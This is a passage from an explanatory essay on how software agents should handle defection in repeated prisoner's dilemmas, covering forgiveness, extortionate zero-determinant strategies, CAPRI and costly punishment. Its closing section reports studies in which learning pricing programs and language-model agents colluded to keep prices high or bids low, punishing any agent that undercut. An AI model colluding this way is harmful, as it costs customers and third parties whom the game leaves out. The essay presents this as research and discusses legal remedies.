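Against a permanent defector, they make the same moves. Both cooperate in the first round and score 0, so both defect in the second and score 1. Win-stay, lose-shift treats mutual defection as a loss and switches back to cooperation. Forgiver has delivered its one punishment and also cooperates. The cycle then repeats, and the agent averages 0.5 points a round while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Over a hundred rounds, the expected totals are:

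| Strategy | Its total | The defector's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 99 | 104 |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 66 | 236 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50 | 300 |
| Forgiver | 50 | 300 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 500 |

The defector earns 300 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating throughout, so it loses nothing by defecting. If the game may end after any round, it gains, because each cycle begins with the 5 and the 1 comes only if there is another round. Its weighted average is then (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is above 3 for every δ below 1 and is 3.11 at δ = 0.9. Neither strategy is therefore a partner strategy with the textbook payoffs, however long the game is likely to last.

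This result depends on the payoffs. One round of punishment deters constant defection when δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 here. If mutual cooperation earned 4 points instead of 3, the threshold would be 1/3, and both strategies would deter in most repeated games. A designer who cannot change the payoffs can make the agent a little less forgiving. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes a partner strategy again at δ = 0.9 if it cooperates after mutual defection with a probability below 8/9. This small change barely reduces its losses to a fixed defector, because it still cooperates in almost half the rounds.

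In return, these strategies recover quickly from errors, although this depends on whether the players move at the same time. When two win-stay, lose-shift players move simultaneously, an accidental defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate. With 1 percent errors, they average 2.95 points. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported the strategy's "unexpected success" in evolutionary simulations. However, it has a drawback for an agent meant to be cooperative. A player that accidentally defects against an opponent that always cooperates earns 5 points, counts that as a win, and keeps defecting until another error occurs.

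When two Forgivers move simultaneously, a single error makes them take turns exploiting each other, as tit-for-tat players do, until a second error occurs. The second error always restores cooperation, so they average about 2.75 points when errors are rare. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) shows that when players move in turn, Forgiver recovers from an accidental defection within three rounds, while tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift do not recover without another error. Software agents that exchange messages usually take turns, so a designer should check the order of moves before choosing a strategy.

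### Where each side is right

Strict reciprocators can accept the calculations about errors and still object to forgiveness. In a short match between reliable programs, an error may never occur, and forgiveness then only helps defectors. Strict reciprocators can instead repair errors through contrition, in which the offender accepts its punishment and a permanent defector gains nothing extra. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two methods and found that forgiveness works very well when the other players have not adapted to errors, and contrition when they have. But contrition fails when the two sides disagree about who offended, as they may after one of them misreads a move.

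Whether an agent should forgive depends on its mix of opponents, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one move in a hundred goes wrong and every opponent is either a strict tit-for-tat player or a permanent defector. In a long match with a tit-for-tat player, an agent that forgives a third of all defections averages 2.92 points a round, while a strict agent averages 2.25, because one forgiving side is enough to end a feud. Against a defector, the forgiving agent scores about 0.33 points a round less than the strict one. Overall, it scores higher unless more than about two thirds of its opponents are defectors. In matches of a hundred rounds, feuds have less time to lower scores, and the break-even point falls to about 50 percent. If the agent forgives only one defection in ten, the break-even point in long matches is about 85 percent.

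The value of cooperation also matters. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations that started as random mixtures of 26 simple strategies. The strategies played the alternating game with a 5 percent error rate, and cooperating reduced a player's own payoff by 1. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each outcome.

| Benefit of cooperation | Always defect | Grim trigger | Mixture with Forgiver |
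|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

At a benefit of 3, Forgiver made up 83 percent of the mixture and held its position even though defectors exploited it in every second round. Two Forgivers scored about 175 points each in a match, while a permanent defector scored only 148 against a Forgiver and 10 against another permanent defector. When the benefit was only 2, grim trigger won most often. Higher error rates also made the cooperative outcome harder to reach. Frequent errors do not always favour forgiveness, because they reduce what cooperators earn from each other as well as creating more feuds to repair.

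Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied these questions in an experiment with 384 people. Participants played donation games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, and in the main conditions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. In games with errors where cooperation was valuable enough to be an equilibrium, people cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors.

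The researchers then estimated which strategies people had used and calculated what each strategy would earn per game against that mix.

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
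| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

Always defecting was best when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, players did better by overlooking the first defection, even though between 14 and 23 percent of players always defected. At a ratio of 2, though, the better lenient strategy eventually stopped cooperating for good, and returning to cooperation after a punishment became worthwhile only at higher ratios.

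Tit for tat was never far behind. At a ratio of 4, it earned about 2 percent less than tit for two tats, while grim trigger earned 19 percent less. The games averaged only eight rounds, so feuds had little time to develop, and the experiment is therefore stronger evidence against permanent retaliation than against tit for tat. It also provides little support for win-stay, lose-shift, which almost nobody used and did badly at every ratio.

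Leniency succeeded partly because opponents did not exploit it. At the two highest ratios, a player that defected in the first round and then followed tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, but nobody seems to have tried it. Tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any condition, because an opponent could exploit it by alternating between cooperation and defection. People with thirty seconds per move may overlook that strategy, but a learning program that plays thousands of games may well find it. That is a reason to prefer generous tit for tat, which forgives at random, with a probability that stays below a known limit.

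An agent that deals with several partners at once may need to forgive more. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* that cooperation requires more forgiveness when behaviour in one game spills over into another.

The limit on generosity deters opponents that want to maximize their own points, but not those that mainly want to finish ahead. An opponent that always defects against an agent that forgives a third of the time pulls ahead by an average of 1.67 points per round, whereas against tit for tat it would finish only 5 points ahead over the whole match.

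## Third view: never let the other side come out ahead

The third view concerns opponents that care more about finishing ahead than about their own score. On this view, an agent should use a rival strategy, which never earns less than the other side, even if that means giving up some of the gains from cooperation. The case for rival strategies is strongest when the other side can later use its lead against the agent, as a company might against a competitor in the same market.

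Always defecting is the crudest rival strategy. Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could also make an opponent cooperate for less than an equal share. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some can.

### Forcing a relation between two payoffs

Press and Dyson found that an agent that remembers only the last round can fix a linear relation between its own long-run average payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. If Alice averages a points per round and Bob averages b, an extortionate strategy for Alice enforces

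a − P = χ(b − P).

The extortion factor χ (chi) is a number above 1 that Alice chooses. Her gain above the payoff for mutual defection is χ times Bob's.

The idea of the proof is a piece of bookkeeping. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be Alice's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, and let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with those outcomes. She cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Her strategy gives the same share as p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, because in a long match it makes no difference whether one starts counting in the first round or the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

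(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

The equation holds however Bob changes the four shares, and Alice alone sets their multipliers. The players' average payoffs are weighted sums of the same shares. If Alice sets each multiplier in proportion to (her payoff − P) − χ(Bob's payoff − P), the equation becomes the extortion relation. Press and Dyson derived this relation from a matrix whose determinant is zero under this choice, so they called the family zero-determinant strategies.

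Their example has an extortion factor of 3. The table shows how the probabilities follow from the payoffs.

| Last round (Alice, Bob) | Alice's payoff − 1 | Bob's payoff − 1 | First minus three times second | Alice's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

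Dividing by 26 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Any divisor of at least 13 would enforce the same relation, and a larger one makes Alice react more slowly.

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and she averages 3.73 points per round to his 1.91. If he always defects, she stops cooperating after the first mutual defection, and each gets 1 point per round from then on. Over a hundred rounds against a persistent defector, an extortioner that opens with a defection scores 100 points, the most any strategy can get. Tit for tat, which belongs to the same family with a factor of 1, scores 99.

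Other members of the family control the opponent's payoff directly. With the probabilities (4/5, 2/5, 2/5, 1/5), for example, Alice holds Bob to exactly 2 points per round, whatever he does. A longer memory does not help him. Press and Dyson prove that any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well against her as some strategy with a memory as short as hers.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose Bob has been defecting against the factor-3 extortioner, Alice, and cooperates once before going back to defecting. He gets 0 in that round instead of 1. Alice then cooperates with probability 7/26 in the next round, and once she does, she continues with probability 1/2 each round while he defects. On average she cooperates for 7/13 of a round. Each round she cooperates gives him 4 extra points, so he gains about 2.15 points on average. After subtracting the point he lost, his net gain is about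 1.15, and Alice's is three times that.

A learner that looks only at its own score will cooperate more because cooperating raises that score. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run the learner ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 points per round while the extortioner earned 3.94. They did not prove that every learner follows such a path. The extortioner's demands are also limited, because as the factor grows, the learner's best payoff falls towards 1 and its incentive to cooperate disappears. The extortioner's own payoff never exceeds 4.33.

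If Bob believes Alice might change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate to pressure her into changing it. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When Bob refuses, he loses up to 0.91 points per round and Alice loses up to 2.73, so she has more reason to give way. But if her strategy is fixed, he loses those points and gains nothing by resisting.

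### Winning matches and losing tournaments

Extortion works badly against opponents that demand as much for themselves. If Alice and Bob both use a factor of 3, each one's gain over the mutual-defection payoff must be three times the other's. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so they average 1 point each. An extortioner also averages 1 point per round against tit for tat, whose long-run average always equals its opponent's.

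Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| A generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
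| Extortioner with factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The extortioner beat most of its opponents but finished almost last, because it spent 65 percent of its rounds in mutual defection. The best strategies, which researchers had trained to maximise their score, cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones.

Evolving populations also move away from extortion. If one unconditional cooperator lives among factor-3 extortioners and everyone plays everyone else, the cooperator earns 1.91 points in each match, while the extortioners earn 3.73 against the cooperator and 1 against each other. With four players in all, everyone averages 1.91. In a larger population, the cooperator averages more than the extortioners, and its strategy spreads. In general, this requires a population of more than χ + 1, where χ is the extortion factor.

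*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes extortion as a catalyst for cooperation. Extortioners can spread among constant defectors because they score no worse than defectors, and their presence then allows cooperators to spread. Extortion lasts longer when two separate populations play against each other. It benefits the population that evolves more slowly, much as a player can gain by fixing an extortionate strategy and leaving the opponent to adapt.

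Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous zero-determinant strategies can replace any non-cooperative one in all but the smallest populations. A generous strategy does the opposite of an extortionate one. It bears the larger share of any shortfall below the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so it never finishes ahead. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) considers extortioners that recognise their own kind and don't extort them, and predicts that opponents will evolve ways around the recognition.

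### When evolution favours partners and when rivals

The same reasoning about population size applies to rivals in general. In a population of two, a player spreads its strategy by scoring more than the other, even if both score badly. As the population grows, a player's standing depends less on the harm it does to one opponent and more on what it earns with the rest. In their survey of partners and rivals, Hilbe and colleagues report that small populations favour rivals and large ones favour partners.

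More partner strategies exist when the benefit of cooperation is higher, so evolution is more likely to produce one. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of b, a player that reacts only to its opponent's last move can forgive up to a fraction 1 − 1/b of defections and remain a partner. This limit is 1/3 when b is 1.5 and 5/6 when b is 6. Frequent errors favour rivals. Short games do too, because no partner strategies exist below a certain continuation probability.

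An agent's designer can apply these findings, but with some care, because they concern populations in which successful strategies spread by imitation or reproduction. A company that sells one agent to thousands of customers does not have to let this happen. The findings still suggest that rival strategies are likely to turn up in markets with few participants and in brief dealings where cooperation adds little.

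### How people respond to extortion

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against a computer program that used one of four zero-determinant strategies. The payoffs were the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0, in tenths of a euro. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

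In theory, a person playing against any of the four programs would earn the most by cooperating in every round. The table shows each program's average payoff per round if the person did this, alongside its actual average.

| Program | People | If the person always cooperated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 16 | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 14 | €0.331 | €0.208 |
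| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.300 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the mathematics guarantees, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 percent against generous ones. The gap widened over time. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. Against strong extortion, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 per round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029.

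Hilbe and colleagues attribute the resistance largely to a concern for fairness, and more than half the participants said that equality had influenced them. But reciprocity may explain part of it. People cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and sometimes defected after mutual cooperation, so anyone who tended to copy the program's last move would have cooperated less with them, whether or not they noticed that the split was unfair.

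*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports conditions in which people did give in. The experiment used the same strong extortion and strong generosity programs with 256 students, and varied the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. When students did not know, the generous program did better, even over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, neither program had a clear advantage.

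People seem to resist extortion when they think that someone on the other side might respond or deserves to lose. People who know they are dealing with a program may settle for what it offers, so human resistance may not be enough to keep software agents fair.

Human extortioners also respond to incentives. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played for a €10 bonus that rewarded the more competitive player. Extortioners earned less than generous players before the bonus and more after it, and retaliation by their partners did not make the extortioners more cooperative. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player the power to replace a partner. Players who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents per round, while their partners earned 16.1. Those who had the same position but did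 not extort earned 22.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to extort in several social dilemmas. They succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in the other dilemmas their attempts ended cooperation.

### Strategies that do not bend

An agent can also be designed to resist extortion. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands, which they call unbending strategies. To maximise its own payoff against an unbending strategy, an extortioner must lower its extortion factor towards 1, where it offers an equal split.

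Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, study PSO Gambler, an example that works with the textbook payoffs. Researchers tuned this memory-one strategy with an optimisation algorithm. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never does after exploiting the other player. It cooperates about half the time after being exploited and 12 percent of the time after mutual defection. The table gives long-run averages, with the extortioner's first in each pair.

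| Extortion factor | Against always cooperate | Against PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31, 2.54 | 2.14, 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 1.99, 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1.91, 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 1.86, 1.17 |

A higher factor makes the extortioner break off mutual cooperation more often, and PSO Gambler is slow to resume it. At a factor of 3, both players defect in almost two thirds of rounds. PSO Gambler scores 0.61 points per round less than it would by giving in, so its resistance, like any deterrent, benefits it only if the extortioner changes course.

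Chen and Fu also list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending, but with the textbook payoffs this is true only in a looser sense. A factor-3 extortioner averages 2.36 against it, and even an extremely greedy one gets less than 2.67, so a fair offer that secures 3 is still better. Among unfair offers, though, greedier ones earn more. The strict definition holds when T + S is less than 2P, and in such games an extortioner can even score less than its opponent. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with a factor of 2 averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. Extortion therefore guarantees a lead only in games where the payoff for being exploited is not too low.

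Unbending strategies can also influence learners that are not extortioners. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu consider a learner in the donation game that reacts only to its opponent's last move. Against one class of unbending strategies, the learner's best policy is always to return cooperation if the benefit is at least 1.62 times the cost. At lower ratios, its best policy can be to defect constantly.

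Zero-determinant strategies can also enforce fairness. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends them to games whose payoffs change as play proceeds. Its algorithm lets an agent learn from experience, without the opponent's help, to keep the two payoffs equal or nearly so. A selfish opponent can then raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's too. The agent gets the security of a rival strategy without demanding a larger share.

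### Friendly rivals

Tit for tat keeps payoffs equal, but two copies of it cannot recover from a mistake. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek searched for strategies that offer the same security without this fault. They considered games that never end, and strategies that make a definite choice after every history, with no randomness. Their two main criteria were:

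- **Efficiency.** Two copies cooperate in almost every round when errors are very rare.
- **Defensibility.** Without errors, no opponent can get ahead in the long run, whatever has happened before.

A strategy that is both efficient and defensible is called a friendly rival. Tit for tat is not efficient. Win-stay, lose-shift is not defensible, and neither is any other strategy that keeps offering cooperation to a permanent defector. None of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies is a friendly rival. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only 8 are both. About 18 quintillion strategies remember three rounds, and a supercomputer search found about 7 trillion friendly rivals among them.

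Murase and Baek concentrate on one of these, CAPRI, because people can follow its rules. The name comes from the initials of the first four rules and the "in" of the last:

1. **Cooperate** if both players have been cooperating.
2. **Accept** punishment after mistakenly defecting from mutual cooperation.
3. **Punish** an opponent that defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
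4. **Recover** cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. **In** all other cases, defect.

Suppose two CAPRI players have been cooperating and Bob's move goes wrong, as the asterisk shows.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Points (Alice, Bob) | Rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D* | 0, 5 | |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | Alice punishes, Bob accepts |
| 3 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both return to cooperation |

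The players recover in two rounds. No defensible strategy can recover faster, because it must answer the defection at least once. The moves are the same as in Farrell and Maskin's one-round penance. The agent needs to remember three rounds because Bob might defect again in round 3. If it remembered only two, it would see its own defection followed by Bob's, and could not tell whether Bob was committing a new offence or fairly punishing the agent's mistake.

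If Bob keeps defecting, none of the first four rules applies after Alice's first punishment. She cooperates in round 1 and defects in every later round, scoring 99 points in a hundred rounds to his 104, the same as tit for tat. Unlike a grim trigger player, she cooperates again if he cooperates once, even after a long run of mutual defection. He gets 0 and she gets 5 in the round when he returns to cooperation, so he cannot get ahead by repeatedly cooperating and then defecting again.

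Murase and Baek point out that a player can announce this strategy openly, since knowing it gives the opponent no way to get ahead. Its rules also do not depend on the exact payoffs, whereas a zero-determinant player has to calculate its probabilities from them.

CAPRI has weaknesses that its performance against copies of itself does not reveal. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, CAPRI punishes once and returns to cooperation, but the partner retaliates for the punishment. CAPRI's fifth rule then applies, and both players are soon defecting. They keep defecting until CAPRI cooperates by accident. When errors are rare, the pair averages only 2 points per round, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players earn. Misread moves can also cause two CAPRI players to stop cooperating. If Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation for a defection, each thinks the other defected first, and both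 are defecting within four rounds.

The evolutionary evidence for friendly rivals depends on how easily they arise. In the simulations in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, 1 percent of new strategies were CAPRI and the rest were simple ones that reacted only to the opponent's last move. CAPRI dominated in almost every condition. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) instead drew new strategies from all those with up to three rounds of memory. When everyone played everyone else, friendly rivals made up only about one in a thousand players, because ordinary partners or rivals usually did well enough.

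Friendly rivals became dominant when the researchers divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Players played only within their pair but sometimes copied strategies from outside it. A strategy survived within a pair by not losing to its opponent, and it spread to other pairs by earning a high payoff against copies of itself. Friendly rivals could do both. As long as new strategies appeared often enough, they made up most of the population, and cooperation was close to 100 percent even when its benefit was low. A programmer does not have to wait for such a strategy to arise by chance, so the rarity of friendly rivals matters less for designed agents than for evolved ones.

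### Should an agent exploit unconditional cooperators?

Murase and Baek add a third criterion, distinguishability. It requires a strategy to earn strictly more than an opponent that always cooperates, when errors are possible but very rare. CAPRI meets this criterion, but how it does so is easy to miss in the five rules.

Suppose Alice plays CAPRI, Bob always cooperates, and Alice defects by mistake. She cooperates in the next round to accept her punishment, but Bob cooperates too. No rule tells her to cooperate after an unpunished defection, so she falls back on the fifth rule and defects. She then keeps defecting, earning 5 points a round to his 0, and a single further mistake by either player does not normally restore cooperation. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, she can expect to exploit him in more than a third of the rounds of a hundred-round match. She may also defect at first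 against an opponent that does not always cooperate but forgives her first mistake, because its response to that mistake is the same as Bob's.

The argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators is that it keeps their numbers down and so denies defectors an easy source of points. In a population of tit-for-tat players that make no mistakes, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, like everyone else. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, a process biologists call neutral drift. A constant defector then earns 5 from each of them and, in a long game, about 1 from each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population, the defector averages more than 3 and begins to spread.

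This conflicts with the aim of a cooperative agent, which is to protect itself from defectors without doing to others what defectors do. The unconditional cooperator has harmed nobody. In practice it may be a trusting customer or a simple program that cannot retaliate, and the benefit to the population does not help whoever bears the loss.

The benefit is also smaller than the argument suggests. In Murase and Baek's later simulations, neutral drift could still replace CAPRI, because some other cooperative strategies score exactly as well against it as it does against itself. A steady supply of new strategies protected friendly rivals better, since some of the newcomers were rivals that drove out the vulnerable cooperators. Drift also requires strategies to spread by copying, so unconditional cooperation cannot take over by accident among agents whose strategy is chosen by a developer.

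A strategy can be a friendly rival without meeting the third criterion. Murase and Baek's proof that no newcomer is more likely than chance to replace a friendly rival uses only the partner and rival conditions. Four of the eight friendly rivals with two rounds of memory fail the third criterion, as do about 39 percent of those with three. When errors are very rare, these strategies earn no more than an unconditional cooperator when playing against it, so they must cooperate with it in almost every round.

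## Fourth view: leave, contract or appeal to outsiders instead of retaliating

In the first three views, the agent protects itself by defecting, and they disagree mainly about how often it should. Supporters of the fourth view want it to rely less on defection and, where possible, to find another partner, sign a contract or call in an outsider. Retaliation often hurts the agent as well as the opponent, and it can start a feud. It can also hurt people whose payoffs the game leaves out, such as the customers of two firms that use retaliation to keep each other's prices high. The alternatives may avoid much of this harm.

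### Withholding cooperation and paying to punish

"Punishment" covers two different acts. A tit-for-tat player punishes by withholding cooperation, which scores 1 point instead of 0 in a round when the opponent defects. Costly punishment means giving something up to make the other player lose more.

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues recruited 104 people from colleges around Boston to play repeated games with a 75 percent chance of another round. In some sessions, players could only cooperate or defect. In others, they could also punish.

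| Move | Effect on the player | Effect on the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 or +3, depending on the session |
| Defect | +1 | −1 |
| Punish | −1 | −4 |

A player who punishes instead of defecting gives up 2 points to take 3 more from the other player. The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 percent where cooperation gave the other player 2 points, and from 43 to 60 percent where it gave 3. But average payoffs did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation.

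The people who punished most earned the least. In the sessions with the smaller benefit, the five top earners never punished. One game from those sessions shows why. A player cooperated once, but the opponent defected. The player then punished for four rounds while the opponent kept defecting, and finished with −10 points to the opponent's −9. If the player had defected for those four rounds instead, the totals would have been −2 and 3. Punishing narrowed the opponent's lead from 5 points to 1, so a player who cared only about relative standing might have accepted losing 8 points to do so.

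This is evidence against costly punishment, but not against tit for tat. The top earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, while the low earners responded with punishment, and Dreber and colleagues describe the top earners' play as similar to tit for tat. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer tit for tat to a more forgiving rule. Players' moves were never changed by accident, so they had less to gain from forgiveness than players in the later experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber.

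*When Punishment Pays* objects that the result follows from the design. Two players can already sustain full cooperation with tit for tat, so a move that costs the punisher extra can only lower payoffs. In a larger group, a player who defects hurts cooperators and free riders alike, while costly punishment can target one person. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* cites group experiments in which punishment raised everyone's average profit over many rounds, although Dreber and colleagues knew of only one such result in 2008. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that punishment can also build a reputation that deters onlookers.

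Later work on two-player games supports the original finding. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them did not make this more likely, and in some conditions it made them more likely to defect and retaliate. *Punishment*, a review of its uses in humans and other animals, warns that much of the evidence that punishment reforms cheaters is correlational, and that players may instead be responding to the cooperation around them.

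An agent in a two-player game therefore has little reason to sacrifice extra payoff to hurt a defector. It is harder to say whether the agent should also give up the kind of retaliation that requires less sacrifice.

### When the agents' cooperation is the harm

Two sellers who each choose between a high price and a low one may also be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 points if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 5. Cooperation here means forming a cartel, which retaliation against defectors keeps together and which raises the sellers' joint profit from 2 points to 6 at their customers' expense.

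Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can arrive at this arrangement by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry gives the long-run profit from charging a certain price after a certain recent history of prices. After every round, the program revises the entry it has just used:

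new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round can move the estimate. Economists call δ a discount factor, which plays the same role as the continuation probability. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Because the formula includes the next situation, a program can learn that undercutting brings a good profit now and a price war afterwards.

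In the baseline market, two such programs competed with no instructions to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market. They typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but it remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when sellers had different costs and when the market changed randomly.

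A short price war can be enough to deter undercutting, so the programs did not need a grim trigger to keep each other's prices high. At δ = 0.9 with the textbook payoffs, a seller expects 30 points in total from keeping the price high. If it undercuts once and both sellers then spend one round at the low price before recovering, it expects 30.2, so undercutting is still slightly better. With two rounds at the low price, it expects only 28.6.

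High prices alone do not prove collusion, so the test is what happens after a price cut. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs without memory raised prices even more than programs that could remember. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, so these had probably just failed to find their best price.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions before their behaviour settled. At one price change a day, 300,000 repetitions would take more than 800 years, although the programs began raising prices much earlier. Language models avoid much of this delay because they can follow a plan written in ordinary language from the first round. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided product markets between them without communicating. The possible harm is large. In the two-seller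 market that *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses to test GPT-4o agents, the monopoly price is 1.93, 31 percent above the competitive price of 1.47.

Buyers can collude as well. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and nets 0.5, but if each bids 0.1, they receive the same shares and net 0.9 each. In the prompt, Yao and colleagues explained the advantage of low bids and told the agents to match a low bidder and punish one that exploited them. The agents moved close to the outcome that was best for them jointly. The paper's measure of social welfare adds up only the bidders' payoffs, so by that measure the agents cooperated almost perfectly, even though the network's revenue in the example would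 fall from 1 to 0.2.

In the model that Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' behaviour, the weight an agent gives to other players' payoffs falls almost to zero as soon as one of those players departs from the cooperative level. In games with more bidders, agents that saw only the total of all bids did not reach the jointly best outcome. Hiding individual moves may therefore weaken a cartel, but it would also make honest reciprocity harder.

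Axelrod's four virtues (being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear) would also make an agent very effective in a cartel. A designer cannot fix this by choosing a better rule for the two-player game, because the game's payoff table leaves out the customers. The agent needs instructions about whose losses count, or its owner needs a reason to care about the customers' losses.

The law can supply that reason. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) contrasts fixed fines with damages, which grow with the size and duration of the overcharge. In the example above, each seller gains 2 points per round from collusion. A fixed fine of 50 points cancels the gain from 25 rounds but only a quarter of the gain from 100. Damages of 2 points per round cancel the gain however long the collusion lasts, provided that someone detects it.

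### Leaving for another partner

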